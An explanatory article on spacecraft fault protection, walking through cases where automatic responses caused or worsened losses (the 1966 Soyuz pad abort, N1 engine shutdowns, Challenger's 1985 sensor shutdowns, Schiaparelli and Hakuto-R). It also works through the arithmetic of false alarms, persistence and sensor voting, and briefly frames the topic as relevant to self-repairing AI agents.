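# Spacecraft Fault Protection That Caused the Failures It Was Meant to Prevent, and the Lessons for AI Agents

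## What is fault protection, and why must a spacecraft act without asking?

Fault protection is the set of measures, on board a spacecraft and on the ground, that detect and respond to the craft's faults. European engineers often call it FDIR, for fault detection, isolation and recovery, and NASA also calls it fault management. Much of it is software that runs without human intervention. When a measurement stays out of bounds for long enough, the onboard computer turns equipment off, switches to a backup unit, or puts the craft into a reduced state to wait for instructions.

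Automatic responses like these have saved missions, but in documented cases from the 1960s to November 2026, they also started the loss of a spacecraft or made a modest problem much worse. The reasons also matter for AI agents, which are AI models that carry out a task in many steps by using tools, such as running commands or changing files. These agents now detect and repair some of their own errors without a human confirming the repair, an arrangement spacecraft engineers have worked with for about sixty years.

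### Why advice from Earth comes too late

A radio signal travels at the speed of light and takes only about 1.3 seconds to reach the Moon, according to Greenwood (2026), in *NASA Reveals What Happens When Voyager 1 Reaches Historic Distance*. It takes 3 to 22 minutes to reach Mars, whose distance from Earth varies between roughly 55 and 400 million kilometres, and 33 to 54 minutes to reach Jupiter. Voyager 1, the most distant spacecraft, passed one light-day from Earth on November 18, 2026, so a command now takes about 24 hours to arrive and the reply takes another day.

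The signal delay counts twice, because news of a fault must reach Earth before controllers can send a command back. When Mars is at its farthest, a spacecraft is on its own for about 45 minutes, even if someone on Earth sees the fault data arrive and immediately sends the right command.

Spacecraft are rarely tracked constantly in real time, as *Chapter 11* of NASA's online spaceflight course, on onboard systems, points out, and a craft may spend long periods with its antenna turned away from Earth while it gathers data. NASA's *Fault Management Handbook* (2012), a draft that the agency had not yet approved, lists the delays that can follow a fault. Hours or days can pass before the craft plays back its recorded data. People then have to understand the problem, discuss it, plan a response, write the commands and get approval to send them, and they may still have to wait for a free antenna.

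When a fault occurs, a spacecraft may not have time to wait for instructions from Earth. NASA uses the term "time to criticality" for how long a fault's effects take to irrevocably compromise a mission goal. This is a matter of seconds during docking, and ranges from seconds down to milliseconds during entry, descent and landing. *Fault Protection Techniques in JPL Spacecraft* (Morgan, 2005) gives an example from Cassini, the Saturn orbiter, whose signals took well over an hour to reach Earth. If a valve failed to close after the spacecraft had raised the pressure in its tanks, the pressure could reach a catastrophic level before the first reading of it reached Earth.

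A craft coasting between planets normally has much longer. But a fault in its attitude (the direction it points) can turn the solar panels away from the Sun, and then its battery will last only hours. The deadline can also pass long before anything looks wrong. If a probe leaks propellant on its way to a planet, the mission is lost once too little remains to do the job there, even if the shortage does not show for years.

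So some responses have to run on board, but designers can choose how many. The Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), the NASA centre in California behind many of the agency's planetary missions, sets a limit in *Fault Protection* (1995), a reliability practice that lists Voyager, Galileo, Magellan and Cassini among its users. Under this practice, a response goes on board only if the ground cannot practically make it, or if the fault needs action within two weeks of detection. People on the ground handle everything else, and they always do the diagnosis. The onboard software treats symptoms, and it often puts a craft into a safe state before anyone has established what went wrong.

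### From a low battery to safe mode

Suppose a spacecraft is orbiting Mars, with solar panels and a battery that normally supplies 28 volts. The numbers are invented, but the chain of events is standard.

Fault protection begins with a measurement. For example, a sensor samples the battery voltage once a second and the computer stores the result. Every later step uses that stored number, so a broken sensor or an old reading can set off the whole sequence even when the battery is healthy. The current revision of JPL's *Design Principles* (2025) requires monitors to reflect the spacecraft's present condition and warns that responses to stale data will inevitably lead to errors.

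A monitor then compares the number with a limit, say 24 volts. A reading of 23.8 registers as a possible fault, but nothing happens yet, because most monitors also have a persistence. This is how long, or how many times in a row, a measurement must be past the limit before the response runs. Here it is ten readings. If a heater switches on and pulls the voltage down for two seconds, the count reaches two, and the next normal reading resets it to zero. Besides filtering out such blips, Morgan notes, persistence can allow for equipment that needs time to start up, or let another monitor detect the fault first. But the ten seconds of counting leave less time for everything that follows, and NASA tells designers to add up all such delays and compare the total with the time to criticality.

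On the tenth low reading, the spacecraft runs the response, a pre-programmed action that in this case switches off the science instruments and other nonessential equipment. On many spacecraft the power hardware does this without the main computer, because a large enough voltage drop stops that computer and everything that depends on it, including the routine for safe mode.

The last step is safe mode, a reduced state in which the craft stops non-essential work, seeks power and a stable attitude, and waits for commands. Our Mars orbiter cancels its stored list of activities, turns its panels to the Sun and changes to a low-gain antenna, which carries little data but works without precise pointing. When needs conflict, JPL puts safe hardware first, then the ability to receive commands, then the ability to transmit. It makes sense to put receiving ahead of transmitting, because controllers can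 still help a craft that can't transmit but can do very little for one that can't receive commands. JPL also forbids the software to restart the cancelled activities until someone on the ground has reviewed the situation, unless the activities were part of a critical event.

Cassini's actual chain was a little more involved. Three generators powered the spacecraft by turning heat from radioactive decay into electricity. According to Morgan, if one shorted out, the power system would detect the low voltage and, once the persistence had run out, isolate all three generators behind diodes, shed non-essential loads, bring the voltage back under control and power up the essential equipment. It would also set flags in memory to record the event. Once the main computer was running again, a second layer of software would read the flags, examine each generator, reconnect the healthy ones and command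 safe mode. The power system would therefore isolate two healthy generators along with the faulty one before the software checked which was which.

### Backup units and timers

Many fault responses end by switching to a backup. Cassini, for example, carried two main computers and a duplicate set of radio equipment. If fault protection or a critical function depends on an unpowered backup, JPL requires that the backup be able to take over without a command from Earth. JPL also asks designers to allow time for the backup to warm up.

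The scheme rests on two assumptions. The first is that faults come one at a time, far enough apart for the first response to finish. The second is that a failure in one unit can neither spread to its backup nor block the switch to it. Engineers call a violation of the second assumption a common-cause failure, in which one flaw or event disables both a unit and its backup. JPL says it wants careful analysis here because it has seen "numerous instances" in which supposedly redundant systems failed to switch to the backup path.

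Frozen software cannot run the check that would detect the freeze, so computers usually have a watchdog timer that working software must keep resetting. If the software hangs, the timer runs out and restarts the computer. This works without diagnosing the fault, but a restart doesn't help if the computer reloads whatever caused it. JPL therefore wants software to detect repeated restarts and to rely on less saved information each time, until it reaches a fully known and tested configuration.

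The command-loss timer applies the same idea to the radio link. Each command from Earth resets it, typically to several days or a week, and if it reaches zero the software treats the silence as a failure on board. On Cassini, the response was to enter safe mode and wait 15 hours, then make a series of changes to the radio equipment, with pauses of five to seven hours in which controllers could try to get through, and finally switch to the other main computer. This cycle would repeat until a command arrived. Morgan lists ground antenna failures among the possible causes of the silence, so a healthy spacecraft could go through all of this because of a problem at an antenna in California or Spain.

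### What the protection is for

JPL's 1995 practice defines fault protection as designing the flight and ground elements together to detect and respond to "perceived spacecraft faults". The aim is to remove single point failures (faults that can each end a mission alone), or at least their effects, and to keep the spacecraft system intact in abnormal conditions. The faults are "perceived" because the software responds to a pattern of numbers, which may or may not come from a real fault.

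For nearly all of a mission, the onboard system should respond to a fault by putting the spacecraft in a safe state in which it can receive commands. The spacecraft should be able to stay in that state for a reasonable time, typically two weeks.

The exception covers what JPL calls critical events, which are manoeuvres, such as entering orbit or landing, that the craft must complete at a set time or lose the mission. A probe that shuts down its engine halfway through its braking burn and enters safe mode will fly past the planet undamaged but fail to enter orbit. During such events, the main purpose of fault protection is to complete the manoeuvre, and the safety of the craft comes second until that is done. JPL still has the exception in its 2025 rules, where it is binding for most of the laboratory's NASA missions and serves as guidance for the class that accepts the most risk.

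JPL also relaxes a second requirement during critical events. Normally, a response that runs when there is no fault must not endanger the spacecraft or the mission, but during these events that is only a goal. This is understandable, since almost any interruption of a landing is hazardous and designers can't guarantee otherwise. But it leaves the rule against dangerous false alarms weakest when a false alarm would do the most harm. To compensate, teams may disable selected monitors during the event. Where one bad sensor could trigger a severe response, such as cancelling a critical sequence, the design must require two independent detections to agree before the response starts.

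### Missed faults, false alarms and harmful responses

A monitor can miss a real fault or report one that does not exist, which is a false alarm. *Fault Management Metrics*, by Johnson, Ghoshal and colleagues, explains that reducing one kind of error increases the other. A limit set closer to normal behaviour catches more real faults but also causes more false alarms. In the Mars example, a limit of 26 volts would catch a failing battery early but would also trip on many ordinary dips. A limit of 21 volts would avoid most of those false alarms, but by the time it caught a real failure, the battery would have lost much of the charge the craft needs to survive.

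Better information makes this tradeoff easier but doesn't remove it. Software can discard readings from sensors that have clearly failed. Johnson and colleagues report that some algorithms for doing this were very valuable on NASA's Space Launch System rocket, while others added less. JPL requires telemetry that shows how close each monitor has come to tripping, so that controllers can adjust limits in flight. Sometimes designers worry about the wrong fault. NASA notes that engineers tend to treat a severe propellant leak as the worst case, but a severe leak is easy to detect, and a small one may drain more propellant before any monitor detects it.

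A missed fault leaves the craft where it would have been without protection, but a false alarm creates trouble that would not have existed otherwise. Johnson and colleagues point out that fault management adds new failure scenarios because its own mechanisms can fail. These scenarios add to an already long list. For the Space Launch System, Johnson and colleagues count more than 16,000 identified ways for something to fail, which combine into about 1,300 scenarios that could lose the mission.

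Most of the losses involved a harmful response, meaning an automatic action that does damage of its own. Such a response can follow a correct alarm as well as a false one, so the harm an alarm can do depends on the action it triggers. Suppose the battery on our orbiter really is low. The monitor trips as it should and safe mode turns the craft towards the Sun, but the turn relies on a sensor that has failed, so the panels end up edge-on to the light and the battery drains faster than before. A table of detection errors would not show this failure, because the alarm was correct. By contrast, a false alarm that only switches off the cameras means losing a few days of science.

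NASA's fault management handbook states as a principle that fault management should always make a system safer and more reliable, and asks designers to check whether the benefit of each detection and response outweighs the complexity it adds. It also warns of a spiral in which engineers start "trying to protect the protection". The principle is sound but hard to meet. According to the same handbook, databases that trace system failures to their causes attribute roughly 80 to 90 percent of them to human error, including errors in design and operation. Yet to keep onboard protection simple, JPL usually does not require it to cover design or operator errors. So a design error in the protection itself comes from the most common source of failure, and often nothing on board guards against it.

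A failure counts as self-inflicted only if an investigation or an official statement ties the harm to a fault protection response, to safe mode or to the way the software handled sensor data. This evidence is needed because a lost spacecraft was usually in trouble already and its fault protection was usually running, so the fact that protection was active doesn't show that it caused the loss. A tank that bursts while the monitors do nothing does not count, because protection failed to prevent the loss but did not cause it. NASA accepts in its software engineering handbook that no system can detect or isolate every catastrophic fault in time.

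The test is strict, so it excludes spacecraft that stopped transmitting without sending enough data to reconstruct how they were lost. It is also biased toward agencies that publish their investigations, over companies and governments that don't. The cases that pass are therefore a minimum count, and they can't by themselves give a rate.

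## How can a false alarm shut down a healthy vehicle?

A spacecraft that enters safe mode by mistake can usually leave it again. During a launch, the standard responses are to shut down an engine or pull the crew capsule off the rocket, and neither can be undone. A false alarm can therefore lead to the loss of the whole vehicle, and one on December 14, 1966, also killed three people.

### The escape rocket that fired on the pad

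That afternoon a Soviet team at the Tyuratam range in Kazakhstan tried to launch an uncrewed Soyuz spacecraft. The Soviet Union never announced what happened. RussianSpaceWeb's *From bad to worse*, by the journalist Anatoly Zak, reconstructs the events from the diaries and memoirs of people who were there.

As the engines began to light, the launch system detected a problem in one of the strap-on boosters, apparently a faulty oxygen valve, and correctly stopped the ignition. The team switched off most of the rocket and walked back to the pad to make it safe.

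The escape system still had power. It used a motor above the capsule to pull the capsule clear of an explosion, and its designers wanted it to protect cosmonauts on the pad as well as in flight. The rocket's gyroscopes no longer had power, but they could keep spinning for up to 40 minutes.

A spinning gyroscope holds its direction relative to the stars. If the angle between a flying rocket and its gyroscope grows past a limit, the rocket has strayed off course and the escape system should fire. But a rocket on the pad turns with the Earth, by a quarter of a degree every minute. The angle reached the limit about 27 minutes after the aborted launch. The Earth turns just under seven degrees in that time, close to the seven-degree tilt that one official's diary gives as the trigger.

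The escape system pulled the empty capsule away from the rocket, and the capsule landed safely by parachute. The explosive charges that freed it also cut its cooling pipes and ignited the leaking coolant. Pumps kept feeding the fire until it reached the hydrogen peroxide tanks in the part of the spacecraft left behind, and then the rocket's main tanks. The fire spread slowly enough at first for most people to escape. An officer who sheltered behind a wall at the edge of the pad suffocated, and two conscripts died after oxygen vapour overcame them in the passages under the pad.

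The gyroscope reading was correct and the limit made sense for a rocket in flight, but the logic didn't check whether the rocket had left the ground. Engineers afterwards blocked all in-flight emergency commands until lift-off was confirmed, and planned a way to disarm the escape system remotely after an abort. They had also had a warning about the fire, because the escape system had set coolant alight in the same way in a test three days before the accident, but the test craft's peroxide tanks were empty and its pumps weren't running. The engineers considered it very unlikely that the system would activate on the pad, and the schedule left no time to investigate further.

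### Thirty engines and one monitor

The N1 was the Soviet Union's Moon rocket, with 30 engines on its first stage. The programme never built a test stand for the whole stage. Each engine could fire only once, so engineers tested two from every batch of six and flew the other four untested. They expected some to fail, and an automatic system called KORD was supposed to shut down a failing engine before it damaged the engines around it.

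Boris Chertok, who led the team that built KORD, lists in *Rockets and People* the four things it measured on each engine: the temperature of the gas leaving the pump's turbine, pressure pulsations in the gas generator that drove the turbine, the speed of the pump shaft, and the pressure in the combustion chamber. When KORD reported a limit violation, the control system shut down that engine and the one directly opposite to keep the thrust balanced. The rocket had enough spare thrust to lose two such pairs at lift-off.

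On the first launch, on February 21, 1969, the rocket lost all 30 engines. Engine 12 shut down a third of a second after lift-off. Explosive cartridges had just opened the propellant valves, and the surge of current set off electrical oscillations in the rocket's long cables. Around engine 12, where the cable layout was worst, the oscillations matched the signal of a pump spinning out of control. The pump was fine, but KORD shut the engine down, along with engine 24 on the opposite side, which had raised no alarm.

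The other 28 engines kept running for over a minute, but vibration had broken two thin pressure-measuring tubes. Hot gas from one mixed with kerosene from the other and caught fire 55 seconds into the flight. At 68 seconds, the fire burned through the insulation on the power cables, which ran in the same bundles as KORD's signal wires. Interference of 25 volts, against a permitted maximum of 15, entered the signal wires, and KORD registered it as dangerous pulsations. All 28 engines shut down almost at once, and the rocket fell 52 kilometres from the pad.

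As was customary, Chertok ran the inquiry into his own system. He found it at fault, which makes his conclusion more credible, and his colleagues reproduced the engine 12 fault using real cables and instruments. None of the 30 shutdowns was warranted, because KORD had reported engine faults that did not exist. The false alarms ended the flight at 69 seconds, but the rocket was also on fire and might have been destroyed soon afterwards even without them.

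Before the second launch, engineers separated the cables, added fireproof insulation and stopped the pulsation readings from triggering a shutdown. Vladimir Barmin, who was responsible for the launch pads, wanted them to block every shutdown for the first 15 to 20 seconds, so that a failing rocket would at least clear the pad. Chertok and his colleagues promised to study the idea but had no time to carry it out. Chertok also told a preparatory meeting that nobody could predict what KORD would do if fire damaged its cables again. The official in charge advised him not to mention this to the commission that would approve the launch.

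On July 3, 1969, the oxygen pump of engine 8 exploded a quarter of a second before lift-off. The remaining engines lifted the rocket about 200 metres, and then all of them except engine 18 stopped within seconds.

This time, some of the shutdowns were warranted, because KORD detected real violations of the pressure and pump-speed limits on engines 7, 19, 20 and 21. RussianSpaceWeb's *Largest explosion in space history rocks Tyuratam* attributes the other 24 shutdowns to KORD too, but acknowledges that the telemetry did not reveal how they happened, and Chertok leaves the question open. The explosion had cut propellant lines and started a fire, so some of the engines may have run out of propellant.

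Whatever stopped the engines, too few were left to hold the N1 up. Its thrust at lift-off was only about 25 percent more than its weight, so it needed roughly 24 engines running. The one engine left was near the edge of the stage, and the rocket tipped over and fell onto the pad with most of its propellant still on board. Nobody died, because the range had evacuated the area, but repairs to the pad lasted until 1972. The exploding pump would probably have destroyed the rocket anyway, but the shutdowns made it fall on the pad.

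For the third launch, on June 27, 1971, engineers blocked the shutdown command for the first 50 seconds. Some engineers worried that the rocket might lose electrical power while its engines were still running, so they also added springs that would set the throttles to steer it away from the pad. RussianSpaceWeb's *Third time is not charm for the N1* describes how the rocket began to roll half a second after lift-off and never recovered, so an alarm would have been correct. With the shutdown command blocked, the engines kept firing. The rocket broke up after about 48 seconds, and its first two stages hit the ground around 20 kilometres away. Chertok estimated that without the block, the rocket would have fallen about one kilometre from the pad and destroyed it.

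### Challenger's temperature sensors

Space Shuttle flight STS-51-F had two automatic engine shutdowns in July 1985. The first came on July 12, seconds before the planned lift-off, when a coolant valve on one of Challenger's three main engines was slow to close. The fault was real, and the Shuttle was still on the ground. It flew 17 days later.

The second shutdown happened in flight. Two sensors on each engine measured the temperature of the gas leaving the high-pressure fuel pump's turbine. If the temperature rose past a limit called the redline, the engine's computer shut the engine down before the pump could explode. The sensors were thin platinum wires whose electrical resistance rises with temperature. They had failed on earlier flights.

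According to NASA's *STS 51-F National Space Transportation System Mission Report* (1985), one of the two sensors on the centre engine began to drift two minutes after lift-off. The other failed a little over a minute and a half later, and the computer rejected its reading, leaving only the drifting sensor in use. At 5 minutes 43 seconds, that sensor's reading crossed the redline, and the computer shut down the engine.

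To screen out broken sensors, the computer discarded any temperature too high to be believable. This one was above the redline but below that cutoff. NASA's *Sensors cited as cause of center engine shutdown on 51-F* (1985), an account in a staff newspaper, gives two reasons engineers thought the pump was healthy. A hot pump would have made an oxidiser valve change position, but the valve had not moved, and the pressures at the engine's outlet were normal.

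Challenger could still reach orbit on two engines, but might not have been able to if the shutdown had come a few seconds earlier. The Shuttle's software automatically disabled the temperature limits on the other two engines, so that more bad sensors could not shut them down. Seven minutes into the flight, Challenger could have reached Europe on a single engine. Jenny Howard, the flight controller responsible for the engines, had the limits switched back on.

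Just over eight minutes into the flight, Challenger passed the point where it could lose another engine and still drop its external fuel tank safely. Seconds later, a sensor on a second engine failed. Three of the six sensors had now failed. Howard called "limits to inhibit", and the crew disabled the automatic shutdown.

It isn't certain that her call saved the engine. The newspaper reported that the engine's remaining sensor was also nearing the redline, but according to the mission report, published the following month, that sensor stayed within its limits. Tom Holloway, who headed the flight directors' office, said it was very difficult to know whether the engine would have shut down, but that the call could have saved the Shuttle. Challenger reached a lower orbit than planned, climbed later, and stayed up a day longer than scheduled.

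### When is an alarm worth acting on?

A computer can respond to an alarm or ignore it, and either choice can be wrong. Let p be the probability that the alarm is real, D the loss if the computer ignores a real fault, R the loss if it responds to a real fault, and C the loss if it responds when the craft is healthy. All three losses must be in the same units, such as dollars or days of science.

On average, ignoring the alarm costs pD. Responding costs pR + (1 − p)C, because the fault may be real and still do some damage, or the craft may be healthy and the response wasted. The computer should therefore respond when

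p(D − R) > (1 − p)C

The left side is the expected benefit of handling a real fault, and the right side is the expected cost of a false alarm.

The hard part is p, which can be low even when the monitor is very good. Suppose a monitor checks a healthy craft once a second, and only one check in ten million gives a false alarm. A year has about 31.6 million seconds, so there will be about three false alarms a year. If real faults come once in ten years and the monitor catches them all, then there is 0.1 of a real alarm a year for every 3.16 false ones:

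p = 0.1 / (0.1 + 3.16) ≈ 0.03

So only about 3% of the alarms are real. Whether the computer should act on them depends on the response. At these odds, responding makes sense whenever D − R is more than about 32 times C. If entering safe mode loses three days of science, it is worth doing as long as it would save more than about 95 days of science when the fault is real. That trade would be acceptable for most of the duration of most missions. If the response could end the mission, a 3% chance that the fault is real is far too low to justify it.

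C also changes during a flight. Stopping an engine does little harm on the pad, but it is disastrous just after liftoff and could end the mission when a probe is braking into orbit. Howard's decisions fit this pattern. She restored the limits when losing a second engine would have meant landing in Europe, and removed them when Challenger needed both remaining engines to reach orbit.

Suppose an exploding engine does 100 units of harm, and shutting one down does 20 while the Shuttle can spare it, whether the alarm is real or false. Then R and C are both 20, and the computer should shut the engine down if p is above 20%. If R and C rise to 80 once the Shuttle can't spare an engine, p has to be above 80%. An alarm with a 50% chance of being real therefore justifies a shutdown only while the Shuttle can spare the engine.

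The N1 was in an even worse position just above its pad. Ignoring a real fault would probably lose the rocket, but shutting down the engines would lose both the rocket and the pad. R was therefore larger than D, which made the left side of the rule negative, so even an alarm that was certain to be correct could not justify the shutdown.

Nobody knows these numbers exactly, because real faults are rare and a false alarm rate measured on the ground may not hold under the vibration and heat of a launch. Before the first flight, the N1's engineers found interference in KORD's power supply and filtered it from 15 volts down to 1, but the filters did not help once the fire had destroyed the insulation.

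### Waiting and voting

The simplest way to raise p is persistence, which means requiring several bad readings in a row. If the monitor in the example needs two, and each false reading is independent of the last, the false alarm rate drops from three a year to about one every three million years. The second reading adds one second of delay. The Shuttle's engine computers required three successive bad readings a second apart, so the third came two seconds after the first.

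Chertok recounts that an oxygen pump on the N1's engines could burn up in less than a hundredth of a second, before KORD could respond. The only solution to a fault like this is a better pump. Valentin Glushko, a rival engine designer, said that no monitoring system could heal "rotten engines".

Voting requires several sensors to agree before the response runs. If two out of three must agree, and they err independently at the same one-in-ten-million rate, the example monitor raises a false alarm about once in a million years. Voting adds little delay when the sensors report together, but it can miss real faults. If each sensor independently misses one real fault in a hundred, a monitor that needs two sensors to agree misses about two in a hundred when it has only two. Adding a third sensor cuts that to about three in ten thousand, which justifies the extra weight.

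The Shuttle had only two of these sensors per engine. That was enough to prevent a false shutdown of the second engine while one sensor still read normally. According to the mission report, the bad reading rose past the redline, then drifted downward, and left the range the computer accepted as valid about three seconds after the crossing. If the other sensor had already failed, those three seconds might have been enough to stop the engine. On the centre engine, the other sensor had failed, so there was no normal reading to override the drifting one.

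These tiny false alarm rates all assume that errors are independent. A drifting sensor that is wrong on the first reading is still wrong on the third, so a persistence test doesn't filter out the error. No persistence test would have filtered out the Soyuz gyroscope angle either, because it kept growing. Voting fails when the sensors share a cause of error. Similarly, a backup guidance unit didn't help Ariane 501, a European rocket lost in 1996, because both units had the same software flaw.

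Even if few false readings have a shared cause, those few can produce nearly all the false alarms. Suppose one false reading in a hundred comes from something that affects every sensor for several seconds, such as interference in a shared cable. Persistence and voting remove nearly all the other false readings, but the shared ones still cause a false alarm about every 30 years. About three quarters of alarms are real, which is far better than 3%. But the false alarm rate is more than 30,000 times the rate from the two-out-of-three calculation, and adding a fourth or fifth identical sensor won't lower it.

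Different kinds of measurement help more than extra copies of the same one, provided they don't share wiring or power. On the N1's first flight, KORD shut down the engines because of some readings while its temperature and pressure readings stayed normal. Similarly, the computer on Challenger's centre engine was already monitoring the outlet pressure, which was normal when the computer shut the engine down. A rule that two kinds of measurement must show a fault before a shutdown would probably have kept the N1's engine 12 running, but it would also delay the response to real faults that show up in only one measurement at first.

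## What happens when a sensor reaches its limit, or when the correct sensor is disbelieved?

Comparing different kinds of measurement helps only if the software responds sensibly when they disagree. Two landers, Schiaparelli at Mars in 2016 and Hakuto-R Mission 1 at the Moon in 2023, crashed after their software correctly detected a disagreement but then treated a working altimeter as faulty. Mars Polar Lander probably crashed in 1999 because its software acted on a false touchdown signal it had stored about a minute earlier.

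### One second of saturation

The European Space Agency (ESA) built Schiaparelli to practise landing on Mars before a larger mission. The lander's inertial measurement unit (IMU) measured rotation and acceleration, and its software added up the rotation over time to calculate the craft's attitude. A radar measured the distance to the ground. ESA's inspector general chaired the inquiry into the crash, and *EXOMARS 2016* (Tolker-Nielsen, 2017) reconstructs the descent from data the lander transmitted on the way down.

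On October 19, 2016, at 14:45:23 UTC, Schiaparelli deployed its parachute. It was 12 kilometres up and moving at 1,730 km/h, according to ESA's *Schiaparelli landing investigation makes progress* (2016). The parachute inflated in about a second and set the craft swinging about two and a half times a second. Within about 0.2 seconds of the peak load, the craft was turning faster than its inertial measurement unit (IMU) could measure.

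A sensor in this state is saturated, meaning it reports its maximum value because the true value is at or beyond its range. The IMU also raised a flag to indicate the saturation. While the flag was up, the software calculated attitude as if the craft were turning steadily at the sensor's maximum rate, when it was swinging back and forth. The saturation lasted about one second, and by the end the calculated attitude was wrong by about 165 degrees.

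An error of 165 degrees in about one second implies a maximum rate of very roughly 165 degrees per second. If the craft swings A degrees to either side, f times a second, it turns at up to 2πfA degrees per second. At 2.5 swings a second, it would reach 165 degrees per second with an A of only about 10.5 degrees. So the software may have recorded a swing of around ten degrees each way as nearly half a turn.

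The swinging soon died down to less than three degrees. Schiaparelli was hanging normally below its parachute, but its calculated attitude was almost upside down.

### An altitude below the ground

The lander dropped its front heat shield on schedule at 14:46:03, and the radar came on 16 seconds later. A radar measures distance along its beam, so the software had to convert that range into a height. If the beam points at an angle θ away from straight down, then over flat ground

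altitude = range × cos θ

Take a range of 3.7 kilometres. With the beam pointing straight down, the altitude is also 3.7 kilometres. At 60 degrees it is 1.85 kilometres, and at 90 degrees the beam is horizontal and the altitude is zero. Beyond 90 degrees the cosine is negative. At 165 degrees,

3.7 km × cos 165° ≈ 3.7 km × (−0.966) ≈ −3.6 km

This is simplified, because the real radar had four antennas, but it shows how a correct range and a wrong angle produced an altitude estimate below ground.

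The software detected a problem when the changes in speed and altitude from the IMU failed to match those from the radar for more than five seconds. The designers had considered only a radar fault as the cause of such a mismatch, not an error in the attitude. They had also reasoned that landing was impossible without the radar, so at 14:46:46 the software started using the radar anyway and combined its range with the wrong attitude.

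The software was programmed to release the parachute and back shell below a certain altitude. A negative altitude met that condition, so it released them at 14:46:49. The thrusters first fired at 14:46:51.

The thrusters were supposed to stop when the craft's energy, calculated from its height and speed, fell below a threshold. Potential energy per kilogram is gravity times height, and gravity on Mars is about 3.7 m/s², so at −3.6 kilometres it is about −13,000 joules per kilogram. To bring the total up to zero, the lander would have needed to fall at more than 160 metres per second, faster than it was moving even when it hit the ground. The energy was therefore below the threshold from the start, and the thrusters stopped after three seconds, as soon as the software that controlled their pulses allowed. They should have fired for 30 seconds, according to ESA's *Schiaparelli landing investigation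 completed*.

Schiaparelli was still 3.7 kilometres up. It fell for 34 seconds and hit the surface at about 150 metres per second (540 km/h). On the way down it switched on its surface instruments, as if it had landed.

### Why the flag did so much damage

The inquiry board named four root causes. The engineers' parachute model predicted much gentler motion than the parachute produced. The saturation flag stayed on too long, and the software handled saturation badly. The team did too little analysis of possible faults and how to recover from them. The project accepted the IMU from its supplier without establishing how long the flag would stay on.

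The board called the flag's duration the fundamental cause. The engineers believed it was 15 milliseconds, but nobody measured it when the unit arrived or tested the unit's behaviour in saturation afterwards. At 165 degrees per second, 15 milliseconds would add an attitude error of about 2.5 degrees. With the radar at 3.7 kilometres, that changes the altitude by less than four metres. The board thought the landing would probably have succeeded with a 15-millisecond flag, and that the other root causes would then probably never have been found.

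The warning did damage by staying up too long. For as long as the flag was up, the software filled in a number, which added rotation that wasn't happening.

The IMU itself seems to have worked. It sat away from the craft's centre of gravity, so its accelerometers also picked up the rotation, and their readings agreed well with those of its gyroscopes. The swing shouldn't have been a surprise. The project's own simulations had shown before the flight that rates above 150 degrees per second were possible, but the engineers didn't study the worst combinations of conditions. When NASA and JPL simulated the deployment with a more detailed parachute model, many runs exceeded the IMU's limit. Tolker-Nielsen also mentions a constant shortage of money, which led the project to remove backup electronics during development, and schedule pressure that encouraged shortcuts in fault protection.

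Even after the saturation, the lander had enough information to detect that its altitude estimate was wrong. The board recommended simple checks. An altitude can't be negative, and it can't go from 3.7 kilometres to below the ground in one second. A lander can't accelerate downwards faster than gravity allows. The software could also have compared its altitude estimate with the planned timeline, or checked its attitude estimate against the radar echoes. That estimate had the lander upside down, which would have pointed the radar at the sky, so echoes from the ground meant the estimate had to be wrong.

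But software also needs something to do when a check fails, and Schiaparelli had no alternative way to land. During the parachute phase, it could have used a crude fallback that ignored attitude and treated the radar range as the altitude. The lander was swinging by less than three degrees, and the cosine of three degrees is 0.9986, so the error would have been only about five metres at 3.7 kilometres. The powered descent would still have needed an attitude, which the board suggested calculating in two axes from the radar. The board believed that Schiaparelli could potentially have landed even after the saturation error.

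### The altimeter that was right

Hakuto-R Mission 1 was the first lunar lander from the Tokyo-based company ispace. It began its descent on April 26, 2023, Japan time, from about 100 kilometres above the Moon. SpaceNews reported that the altitude calculated from its IMU had converged with its laser rangefinder readings and matched them until the lander crossed the rim of Atlas Crater.

There the ground dropped by about three kilometres, so the measured altitude rose by the same amount. The software had a filter that rejected any altitude reading too far from its own estimate. According to ispace (2023), the software classified the jump as a sensor fault and ignored the sensor's altitude data from then on. The filter was a form of fault protection. Ryo Ujiie, ispace's chief technology officer, said it was there "to make our control system more robust against a sensor hardware failure."

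The lander slowed to less than one metre per second and was upright, as planned, but it was still five kilometres above the surface when its calculated altitude was zero. It kept descending slowly until it ran out of fuel, and then fell. At one metre per second, it would have needed about 83 minutes of fuel to reach the ground. A fall of five kilometres in lunar gravity takes less than 80 seconds and ends at about 127 metres per second, which fits the impact speed of more than 100 metres per second that SpaceNews reported.

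The rim accounts for only three of the five kilometres. The company didn't explain the other two in its announcement. Drift may have contributed, because an estimate based on an IMU accumulates error when no outside measurement corrects it.

### How a filter decides that a reading is wrong

An outlier is a measurement too far from the expected value to be believable. To find one, the software first predicts what the altimeter should read. It then takes the difference d between the actual reading and the prediction, and compares it with the size of error that would be normal. Navigation software often calculates this normal error as

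s = √(σₑ² + σₘ² + σₜ²)

Here σₑ is the uncertainty in the craft's estimated position, σₘ the uncertainty in the sensor, and σₜ the uncertainty in the height of the ground below. The filter rejects the reading if d is more than some multiple of s, such as five.

ispace's announcement gives no thresholds, so these numbers are invented. Over a plain, suppose the three uncertainties are 100, 10 and 50 metres. Then s is about 112 metres and the filter rejects anything more than about 560 metres off. A jump of 3,000 metres is about 27 times s, so the filter rejects it, and over a plain that is the right decision.

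Suppose the lander is approaching a crater and the designers raise σₜ to 1,000 metres. The limit becomes about five kilometres, so the filter accepts the jump in the reading at the rim, but it would also accept a broken sensor that was wrong by four kilometres. A terrain map is a much better solution, because the prediction then jumps along with the reading and the difference between them stays small.

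Rejecting one reading can also lead to rejecting all the later ones. The prediction still assumes the old ground height, so later readings also differ from it by three kilometres. If σₑ stays at 100 metres, the filter rejects every one of them. But σₑ should grow, because the software is navigating without an altimeter and its estimate gets less reliable every second. If σₑ grows by ten metres a second, the limit reaches 3,000 metres after about 50 seconds, and the filter accepts the laser again.

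However, a laser that had really failed would be readmitted too. To distinguish the two cases, the software could check the rejected readings. When a working altimeter crosses a cliff, its readings jump once and then change at the rate the IMU predicts. A failed one is more likely to freeze or give scattered readings. Hakuto-R's rangefinder still gave the right altitude after the jump, so it would probably have passed this test.

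The late change of landing site made the error possible. ispace first planned to land in Lacus Somniorum, a plain with few craters. After the critical design review in February 2021, the last major check of the design, it switched to Atlas. Ujiie said the change was meant to maximise the mission's benefit for the company and its customers. Mehta reports in *Moon Monday #129* that ispace chose its target only a month before the December 2022 launch. The company had tested the landing extensively for the plain, but later acknowledged that its simulations did not adequately include the terrain on the new route.

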